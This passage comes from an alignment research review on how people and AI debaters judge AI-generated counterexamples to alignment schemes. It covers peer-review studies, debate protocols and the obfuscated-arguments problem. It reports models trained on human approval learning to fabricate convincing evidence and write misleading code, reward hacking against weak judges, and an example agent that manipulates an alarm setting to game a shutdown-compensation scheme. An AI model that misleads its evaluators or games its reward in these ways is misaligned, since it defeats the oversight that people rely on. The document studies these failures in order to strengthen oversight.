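Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. On average, participants estimated that 10 in 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, but 19 were "bank tellers and feminists" and 20 were "bank tellers and are feminists". That counts against Hertwig's explanation. The effect didn't appear for a second character, James, so the error doesn't occur every time. Hertwig's objection also can't explain the flood result, because the description of the earthquake "causing a flood" didn't join the two events with "and".

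Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, tested sequences of steps, which resemble failure stories more than the Linda problem does. For example, they asked obstetricians how likely it was that a baby in a difficult position would turn and that the mother would then deliver normally. Of 215 physicians, 78% rated a two-step sequence at least as likely as one of its steps. Asking for the probability of each step first made no significant difference, and only one physician gave exactly the product of the two. This suggests that a reviewer who wants a probability for a story has to multiply the probabilities of its steps, not just break it into claims.

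Asking an AI model for the probability doesn't reliably avoid the problem. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), GPT-5 judged combinations of US election results more consistently than people did. But it also sometimes rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, though never as more likely than both.

### From informal objections to formal ones

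A failure story may be only the start of an argument. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes ARC's game as moving from very informal plans and objections to very formal ones. A breaker who thinks a whole plan is doomed should start with a story that shows why. If the breaker can offer only a fiddly technical objection to an informal plan, Demski takes that as a good sign, because the plan seems plausible on its own terms. The builder then has to fill in details before anyone can judge it properly.

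Filling in details often exposes poorly defined words, such as "agent" or "values". Demski sees defining them as part of the same work as filling in the details. In Christiano's story, claim 4 became formal once detection had a probability and cheating had a penalty. Claim 6 can't become formal until somebody defines what it means for people to understand a sensor, and how fast is fast enough.

Demski also thinks the game can work with probabilities. Suppose a builder assumes that at least one of several coin flips will come up heads, and the breaker replies that they might all come up tails. With ten coins the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if all tails would be catastrophic. With a billion coins the builder can ignore the chance, but should state the assumption in either case. The breaker can reply that one improbable case suggests many more like it, which together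 may be too likely to dismiss.

Readers often mistake a breaker's stories for predictions. Demski's example is wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal. Demski argues only that the reward can't rule this out, just as the training data for the vault couldn't rule out the screen reporter. But someone who reads the literature might think researchers are confident that AI systems trained by reward will wirehead.

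A commenter, TurnTrout, objected that people who play this game keep ruling out approaches because of speculative dangers, until only a few contorted options remain. In TurnTrout's example, developers take a network that has learned from human data and reward it for approaching diamonds. TurnTrout conjectured that the early rewards would strengthen the network's existing concept of a diamond before the network had any detailed idea of its own training. A breaker points out that the network might come to pursue the reward itself. People then conclude that simple training by reward can't work, without asking under which conditions the network would do so. TurnTrout thought this reasoning "assumes away the most promising solutions".

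Demski replied that the builder can make this argument, and can run an experiment if the disagreement depends on something testable. TurnTrout accepted that the complaint was mainly about how TurnTrout remembered people playing the game. They still disagreed about how much people can learn about far more capable networks from experiments on current ones. Demski compared making such predictions to guessing at the landscape beyond the next hill.

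Their exchange suggests that proposers who accept a failure story needn't abandon the approach if an easy experiment could show whether the failure occurs in practice.

### What a reviewer can confirm

Of the four conditions, the easiest to confirm for Christiano's story is that the outcome counts as a failure, because machines killing or disempowering everyone clearly would be one. A reviewer can also confirm that the story targets the claim the proposers made, if they wrote it down.

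It is harder to confirm that the case is possible and that the failure follows. The reviewer can check the deductions and test claims 2 and 3 on existing systems. But whether the results would carry over to the systems in the story is partly a matter of opinion. Claim 6 is almost entirely a matter of opinion, and belongs to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research.

A reviewer can show that a story is impossible as told by finding a contradiction, but can't show that it is possible, because the details every story leaves out might contain one. The reviewer therefore has to decide when to stop looking. Two careful reviewers could agree about every deduction in Christiano's story and still disagree about claim 6. They could at least follow the advice that Mellers and colleagues give to scientific opponents, and write down in advance which results would change their minds. For claim 6, they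 might agree to track how often engineers can confirm the real faults that an AI auditor reports, and whether this happens less often as the machines become more complex.

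## How accurately experts judge criticisms written by AI

None of the studies below measured how well reviewers judge an AI critic's counterexamples to alignment schemes. Doing so would require counterexamples whose validity the researchers already knew but the reviewers didn't. The closest evidence comes from scientists who rated AI criticisms of research papers and from safety researchers who compared research proposals.

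### How often the criticisms are correct

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, whose reviews Kim and colleagues split into single points. The rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which each reviewed the same manuscripts and could make up to five criticisms of each paper. The models could read the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web.

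Each scientist assessed reviews of papers from their own subfield. They judged whether the main point of each criticism was correct and clearly stated, then whether it was significant, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
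| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The figures are averages across papers. All three models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but more of their correct criticisms were significant. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best humans is larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.009).

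That column partly reflects the rules on how many criticisms a review could contain. AI reviews were limited to five and averaged 4.2, while human reviews had no limit and averaged 8.8. Human reviewers who also listed typos lowered their own scores. Kim and colleagues say the limit held the models to a stricter standard, but it also made the models pick their strongest points.

The first column is more relevant for counterexamples, because an invalid counterexample refutes nothing, however important its subject. Roughly one in seven to one in five of the AI criticisms were wrong or unclear. The rate for counterexamples could easily be higher, because a counterexample has to satisfy all four conditions, while a criticism can be correct just by pointing out that a paper omits a detail. But newer models may make fewer mistakes than these three.

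### What the false criticisms get wrong

The scientists also wrote comments on the AI reviews, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints from these comments into 16 types. They attribute most of the incorrect criticisms to the three problems that the scientists complained about most often.

In 54 comments, the scientists complained that the AI reviewer didn't know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper left out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but a physicist explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. In another 46 comments, the scientists said the AI reviewer's demands were too harsh or outside a paper's scope.

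In 37 comments, the AI reviewer said something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The paper had an equation for that correction and several lines explaining it.

An AI critic that overlooks a paragraph of an alignment scheme in this way will attack a claim nobody made, or describe a case that the assumptions exclude. A reviewer can catch this error by rereading the scheme, provided its proposers wrote down all their claims and assumptions. The CERN objection is more like a dispute over whether an outcome counts as a failure. The physicist could settle it by citing an established custom, but a new alignment scheme may have no such custom.

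One of the false criticisms came close to being a counterexample. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that a paper had attempted something "mathematically impossible" by estimating how absolute quantities vary together from data that recorded only proportions. The difficulty is real, but the paper's method dealt with it. Both scientists who rated the criticism rejected it, but GPT-5.4, which Kim and colleagues tested as a judge, accepted it. It accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that two scientists had both rejected, and AI reviewers had written ten of those 13.

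Human reviewers misread papers too. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, studied reviews of 3,900 machine learning papers. They used language models to find disputes between authors and reviewers, and used the conference's summary of the reviews to decide who was right. By this rough test, about 37% of the human reviews contained at least one point on which the authors successfully corrected the reviewer. Most disputes came from misunderstandings or missed details. Long reviews make many points, any of which could be wrong, and about 94% of the distinct points were not successfully corrected.

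### How often two experts agree

The correctness rates for AI reviewers are only as reliable as the judgments of the scientists who rated the criticisms. For 27 of the papers, Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate every criticism independently.

| Verdicts of the two scientists | Criticisms |
|---|---|
| Both said correct | 743 |
| One said correct, the other incorrect | 129 |
| Both said incorrect | 36 |
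| Total | 908 |

The scientists agreed on 85.8% of the criticisms, but they accepted most criticisms, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two people who each rejected 11% at random, about the scientists' actual rate, would agree 80% of the time. When one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only 36% of the time (72 of 201 rejections had a match).

Kim and colleagues describe the agreement on correctness as almost perfect, using a statistic designed for lopsided data like these. That is reasonable for the criticisms as a whole, but the scientists often disagreed about which ones were false, and a reviewer of counterexamples mostly needs to identify the false ones.

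The two scientists agreed more about criticisms written by AI than about those written by humans. Based on the separate agreement figures for human and AI reviews, about 25 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected came from AI, although AI wrote only 340 of the 908 criticisms. When one scientist rejected an AI criticism, the other did so roughly 54% of the time, compared with about 20% for human criticisms. This may be because the AI reviewers had to quote the passage or code they were criticising, which made their mistakes easier to find. Developers could easily require the same of an AI critic.

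When two scientists disagree about whether a criticism is correct, one of them is wrong. At least 129 of the scientists' 1,816 verdicts were therefore mistakes, so their average accuracy was at most 92.9%. It could have been much lower, because two scientists who agree can both be wrong.

The scientists agreed less about importance. When both thought a criticism was correct, they gave it the same one of three significance ratings 59.9% of the time. So two reviewers may accept the same counterexample but disagree about whether the proposers need to do anything about it.

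In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied judgements closer to alignment and found less agreement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one pair's preferences with the other's.

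Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised the estimate to 77% and left 92 pairs. For 50 of those pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

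The 77% therefore describes cases that Baig and colleagues selected because somebody was confident and saw a large difference, but a reviewer can't choose which counterexamples an AI critic sends. The rise from 53% to 68% combines the effects of discussion and of leaving out less confident answers. Still, transcripts show that some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, which talking can easily fix. In others, the researchers disagreed about how well a technique would work.

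Comparing proposals is a matter of preference, and nobody ran the experiments to find out which proposal was better. The results are therefore little evidence of how well researchers would check a derivation or a training run, but they are more relevant to failure stories. Christiano's story depends on people being able to improve their sensors faster than machines find ways around them, and whether they can is also a forecast about what would work. If experts agree so little about next month's experiments, they will probably agree no better about this forecast.

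### Convincing and correct

People can find AI criticism impressive without checking it. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submitted papers a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors and committee members that received 5,834 responses, about 2,000 of them on the AI reviews. Respondents rated reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria. The AI reviews scored higher than the human ones on six, and their largest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor points.

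The survey collected opinions from people who chose to answer. Nobody checked whether the technical errors the AI reviews identified were real, and a respondent who believed a false criticism would have given it credit. The survey therefore shows that AI criticism can persuade experts, but not that experts accept only correct criticism.

Biswas and colleagues tested the AI system on known errors. They had one language model plant 783 flaws in published papers and another judge whether a review had found them. Reviews from a single prompt found 43% of the flaws, and reviews from the conference's system, which examined each paper in several stages, found 64%. Even the better system missed more than a third, which is another reason not to assume that work is sound because an AI critic found no flaws in it.

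If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch, the gap between convincing work and correct work will grow. They add that AI systems may make mistakes no human would think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Copies of one model may also repeat the same mistake, and people reviewing a large volume of AI work may hurry.

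Part of this argument applies to any review, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers missed, whoever made them. But the claim that training on approval produces more errors that reviewers miss needs evidence.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training one model to predict human ratings, then training another to earn high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

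| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence, including quotations full of statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed all the tests people wrote for them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. Even so, the reviewer judged the worse program correct, while the better one failed the first test the reviewer tried.

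Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that the training process had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the reward never saw the passages. The trained model could therefore learn only to sound right. When they restored the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while getting less accurate. They did this for only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people.

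Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said that many companies cut long texts in training, and that they themselves had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Their paper hadn't mentioned either choice.

The critique doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training, but it undermines the conclusion that ordinary training on the reading task would have the same effect. The programming result has held up better. The training process cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

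The flawed reading experiment may even be a good model of what happens when developers ask an AI critic for a counterexample to a scheme that has none, or none the critic can find. The critic can't succeed by being right, so if developers reward it whenever a reviewer accepts its answer, training can only make it more persuasive. Developers could reduce this pressure by rewarding the critic for honestly reporting that it found nothing, and by basing the reward on a mechanical check wherever one exists. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of reviewers' acceptance, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

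The ratings of AI reviews support some parts of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues better than others. Human reviewers also make the most common outright mistake in AI reviews, overlooking something the paper says, so there is little sign of errors peculiar to AI. There is more sign that AI reviewers repeat each other. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers and found that about 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. The models had identical instructions and few criticisms each, which may explain some of the overlap.

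The ratings can't directly show how many errors the scientists missed, but the overlap between their rejections gives an estimate. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in a second. Each scientist rejected about 100 of the 908 criticisms, and both rejected 36. If every rejection was right and the two scientists noticed errors independently, there were about 100.5² / 36 ≈ 280 false criticisms. At least one scientist rejected 165 of these, so both would have missed about 115.

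The true number of unnoticed errors could be lower, because some of the rejections must have been mistakes, or higher, because experts tend to miss the same errors. The ratings are therefore compatible with very few unnoticed errors or with well over a hundred.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest settling such questions with tasks whose answers are already known, such as finished research projects that are too recent for the model to have seen. The planted flaws in *Tampered ML* partly serve this purpose. Researchers could do the same for counterexamples by mixing valid ones, such as the rigged shutdown button, with altered versions in which one assumption no longer holds.

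### What a second reviewer adds

A reviewer who judges most counterexamples correctly can still accept many invalid ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI critic sends 100 counterexamples, of which 30 are valid, and a reviewer accepts 85% of the valid ones and 25% of the invalid ones. On average, the reviewer accepts 0.85 × 30 = 25.5 valid counterexamples and 0.25 × 70 = 17.5 invalid ones. The reviewer judges 78% of the counterexamples correctly, but only 25.5 / 43 ≈ 59% of the accepted ones are valid.

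A second, equally able reviewer can help a lot or hardly at all. In the table, a counterexample counts as accepted only if every reviewer accepts it.

| Reviewers | Valid ones accepted | Invalid ones accepted | Share of accepted that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25.5 | 17.5 | 59% |
| Two, independent | 21.7 | 4.4 | 83% |
| Two, with mostly the same blind spots | 24.7 | 14.9 | 62% |

In the last row, the two reviewers reach the same verdict for shared reasons 80% of the time and judge independently the rest of the time. Two researchers who learned the field from the same papers might judge this way. If they made all the same mistakes, adding the second reviewer would leave the figure at 59%.

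The result also depends on the critic. If only 10 of the 100 counterexamples were valid, 27% of those accepted by one reviewer would be valid, and 56% of those accepted by two independent reviewers. A critic that has to produce an answer every time could easily be that unreliable against a good scheme. A more persuasive critic would also lower these shares. If 30 were valid, but training on approval raised the acceptance rate of invalid ones by 18 percentage points, as it did for the programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the valid share of those accepted by one reviewer would drop from 59% to 46%.

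Requiring two independent reviewers to accept each counterexample would discard about 8 of the 30 valid ones, and any of those could have stopped a dangerous deployment. On average, both reviewers reject fewer than one valid counterexample in the whole batch. Nearly all the discarded valid ones are among the 34 or so counterexamples on which the reviewers disagree, of which about 8 are valid.

Reviewers should therefore spend their extra time on the cases they disagree on. They could discuss these, as the researchers in *TASTE* did, and look first for a misread assumption. Each should write down a verdict before the discussion, while their judgements are still independent. Discussion can't help with the four or so invalid counterexamples that both accept, because the reviewers wouldn't know to discuss them. Catching those requires a check that doesn't depend on either reviewer's judgement,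 such as rerunning the code or recalculating the failure.

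## Using other AI systems to test the counterexample

When a reviewer can't check a counterexample by rerunning code or recalculating a result, a second AI system may be able to find a mistake in it. The reviewer doesn't have to trust this system either, as long as it points to something they can check. Researchers have tried this with debates and written critiques. The experiments below used programs, summaries, maths problems and factual questions, but none used counterexamples to alignment schemes.

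### A debate over one step

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human or a weaker AI system picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Suppose an AI critic attacks the shutdown scheme in which an agent receives compensation of N − S when somebody presses its button. The proposers assumed that the agent can't touch the button or its wiring. The critic sends an 8,000-line simulation of a factory and an argument in four steps:

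1. N is the agent's average output over the days when nobody presses the button.
2. Without touching the button, the agent can get staff to press it on every bad day and on no good day.
3. Doing this raises N from 6 units a day to 10.
4. An agent that maximises its score will therefore arrange its own shutdown on bad days, although the proposers claimed it would have no reason to.

A second AI system, the defender, argues for the scheme. It accepts steps 1, 3 and 4 but disputes step 2, arguing that the staff decide when to press the button. The critic replies that staff press it whenever the overheating alarm sounds, and that the agent can change the temperature that sets off the alarm. The defender answers that only engineers can change that setting. The dispute now depends on who can change that setting. The reviewer opens the access list in the proposers' specification, finds the agent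 on it, and rules for the critic without reading the simulation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about a large change to a program. The debate narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one step in running that function, and finally to the version of a library that the production system uses, which a person can quickly look up.

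The ruling on step 2 settles whether the counterexample is valid only if three other conditions hold. The four steps together have to show that the scheme fails. The disputed step has to keep its meaning, because a critic who starts with "every bad day" and ends up defending only "some bad days" can no longer show that N reaches 10. The reviewer also has to be right about the access list, which might be out of date.

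Most importantly, if any step is false, the defender has to dispute that step. The reviewer never examined steps 1, 3 and 4, so the defender's silence about them is good evidence that they are correct only if the defender would have noticed a mistake there and had a reason to mention it.

A ruling against the critic would refute this argument, but the agent might still have another way to get staff to press the button.

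An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the defender. Suppose that 30 of 100 counterexamples are valid, that each of the other 70 contains one false step, and that the reviewer rules correctly on 90% of disputed steps. A defender that can't find the false step disputes a true one.

| How often the defender finds the false step | Valid ones accepted | Invalid ones accepted | Share of accepted that are valid |
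|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 12.6 | 68% |
| 50% | 27 | 35 | 44% |
| 5% | 27 | 60.2 | 31% |

A defender that picks one of 20 steps at random finds the false one only 5% of the time, so after the debate the reviewer knows little more than that 30% of the counterexamples were valid to begin with.

### Critique of a critique

A simpler method is to have the second AI system read the counterexample once and list any apparent mistakes. The reviewer then uses these comments to judge the whole counterexample, instead of ruling on a single step. The second system can also report that it found no mistake, whereas a debater told to defend the scheme has to object to something even when the counterexample is valid. However, nobody rebuts the second system's mistaken comments, so the reviewer has to catch them.

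Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether AI criticisms help people find flaws in summaries. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Reviewers who saw eight criticisms from a model found this flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help. The writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid and 73% of those from unassisted reviewers. But assisted reviewers made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

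In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors hid bugs in the code and recorded each one, so the researchers could check whether a review had found them. CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

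CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews often deleted some of its comments. The edited reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than reviews by people alone. McAleese and colleagues found that reviews with more comments caught more real bugs but also included more nonexistent ones.

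Flaws invented by an AI system could do more harm when people are checking counterexamples than when they are checking code. A programmer who looks for a bug that isn't there loses some time, but if a reviewer believes an invented flaw and rejects a valid counterexample, developers may go ahead with a scheme that fails.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reviewer can correctly reject a counterexample without finding what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws*, a 2026 paper at the AI conference AAAI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out that most research on AI-assisted oversight measures only whether judges reach the right verdict. A judge who reaches it for the wrong reason may be relying on a shortcut that fails on harder problems. The researchers therefore assembled long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with information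 about where the errors are or what they consist of.

In one of their tests, a model reads a programming problem, a proposed solution and an argument about whether the solution is correct, then explains what is wrong with the argument. An explanation counts as correct if it identifies the problem that an expert had noted. When the argument had reached the wrong verdict, the best model was correct 77% of the time and human experts 60% of the time. When the argument had reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, these figures fell to 40% and 26%.

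Experts often disagreed about what was wrong with an argument, and another AI model decided whether two explanations matched, so some low scores may come from different descriptions of the same problem. The drop is still worrying because it suggests that a second AI system will often miss the mistake when a critic is right that a scheme fails but wrong about why.

Recchia and colleagues tested models working alone. Their datasets would let researchers measure whether debates or critiques help a judge locate the real error, but the team didn't run that experiment.

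### Experiments with debate

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read, though part of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting it. The same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic, with nothing hidden from the judges, and found smaller and less consistent gains. The second experiment is the closer comparison, because a reviewer of a counterexample can usually see the scheme, the code and the whole argument.

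In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. A critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the answering model.

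They tried five pairings of strong and weak models. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally. The judge endorsed fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it heard from one side, but in only 16–31% once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all their judges were AI models. But a human reviewer could easily make the same mistake by treating the second system's opinion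 as a substitute for checking.

In the three successful pairings, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged, so one independent critique did almost as much good as a full debate. This may not be true of the factory debate, where the point the reviewer could look up came up only after several replies.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and another argued for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Among people who read a debate and then decided alone, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people questioned a single copy that argued for one assigned statement, which was sometimes false. They chose correctly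 51.3% of the time beforehand and 48.8% afterwards.

The first pair of percentages means that 38 and then 53 of 92 people answered correctly. Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement (p = 0.028). But about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 answers right about 9% of the time. Debate corrected some false beliefs in this experiment but did not make people reliable judges.

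Accuracy was highest when Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which suggests that several reviewers should judge separately and then combine their verdicts.

Developers can also use debate to train the AI systems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with mathematics problems in which a model earned reward when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy eventually declined. Adding a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the answer kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers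 rewarded answers that were actually correct.

In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left less room for careful explanation. A defender trained to defeat counterexamples could learn to defeat valid ones in a similar way. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the systems instead cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

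### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a more basic problem in 2020, after running debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument that contained a false step. The honest debater knew the answer was wrong but couldn't tell which step was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

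Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that this number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the range of possible factors into, say, ten intervals and claiming that each contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers of this kind. If the honest debater picks an interval at random, the dishonest one divides it into ten smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each.

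The honest debater can only insist that the argument has a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

An AI critic could make such an argument against a good alignment scheme, even by accident. For example, its failure story might have 1,000 steps, one of them false. The defender may have simulated the case and seen nothing go wrong, so it has good reason to think the story contains a mistake. If it can't find the mistake, it will probably dispute a true step and lose.

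### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a debate in which the defender doesn't have to find the flaw. The critic, called the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The defender, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks one claim and says whether its probability is too low or too high. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge.

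At the end, the prover gains points in proportion to the error in the final probability if it named the right direction, and loses them if it named the wrong one. It can also gain or lose points along the way, depending on whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its previous ones.

Suppose there is one round with ten claims. One is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true, and the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points. One time in ten it is false, and the prover loses 0.9. The average is

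0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

A prover that knows all ten claims are true would gain 0.1 points every time against the same estimates. That reward is small if the argument depends on all ten claims, because an estimator that believes exactly one is false has concluded that the argument fails, yet it loses only 0.1 points for being completely wrong.

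The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the separate claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. For an argument that needs all ten claims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each claim can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

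Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

A smaller ρ makes training much easier. Developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when it is 10.

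Most counterexamples are chains in which every step is necessary, so they are poorly suited to prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. For a failure story, the critic would need to support each claim with several reasons that don't all depend on the same fact.

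For the guarantee to hold, an honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the human must judge the last one correctly. The guarantee describes which answers training would reward on average over many questions, so a reviewer can't rely on it to show that the outcome of one particular debate is right.

The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists and needs little more computation than the prover. But the procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so nobody can run that procedure. Developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator. Three later co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. The definition of stability had caused the error.

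If a true argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense when the prover argues that something is safe, but when the prover argues that an alignment scheme fails, rejecting a true argument leaves a faulty scheme in use. A reviewer should therefore treat a counterexample that loses such a debate as unproven, and should not take the loss as evidence that the scheme works.

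### When AI systems share the same errors

A second AI system helps only if it notices what the first got wrong. It may miss the error if both are copies of one model, as they were in the debates run by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. Even different models tend to repeat each other. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of cases, compared with 3% for two humans.

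The reviewer's own errors can also be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues note that protocols such as debate assume that a person can judge each small question correctly, though experts will still disagree on some of these questions. They also argue that existing protocols have no good way to combine conclusions whose errors are correlated. For example, a reviewer who misunderstands what the proposers mean by "shutdown" may misjudge every step that mentions it, and judging more steps wouldn't reveal the mistake.

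Checking a counterexample with several different models may help. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven AI judges discussed a debate they had read. In panels made up of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during the discussion, which could be chance, and judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels that mixed models from several companies, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

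Before relying on a defender, developers can test it by planting a false step in valid counterexamples, as the contractors hid bugs in code, and counting how often the defender disputes that step. The result would replace the invented percentages in the first column of the table above. It could still overestimate the defender, because people can only plant mistakes they can think of.

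## Computer-assisted proofs that nobody reads in full

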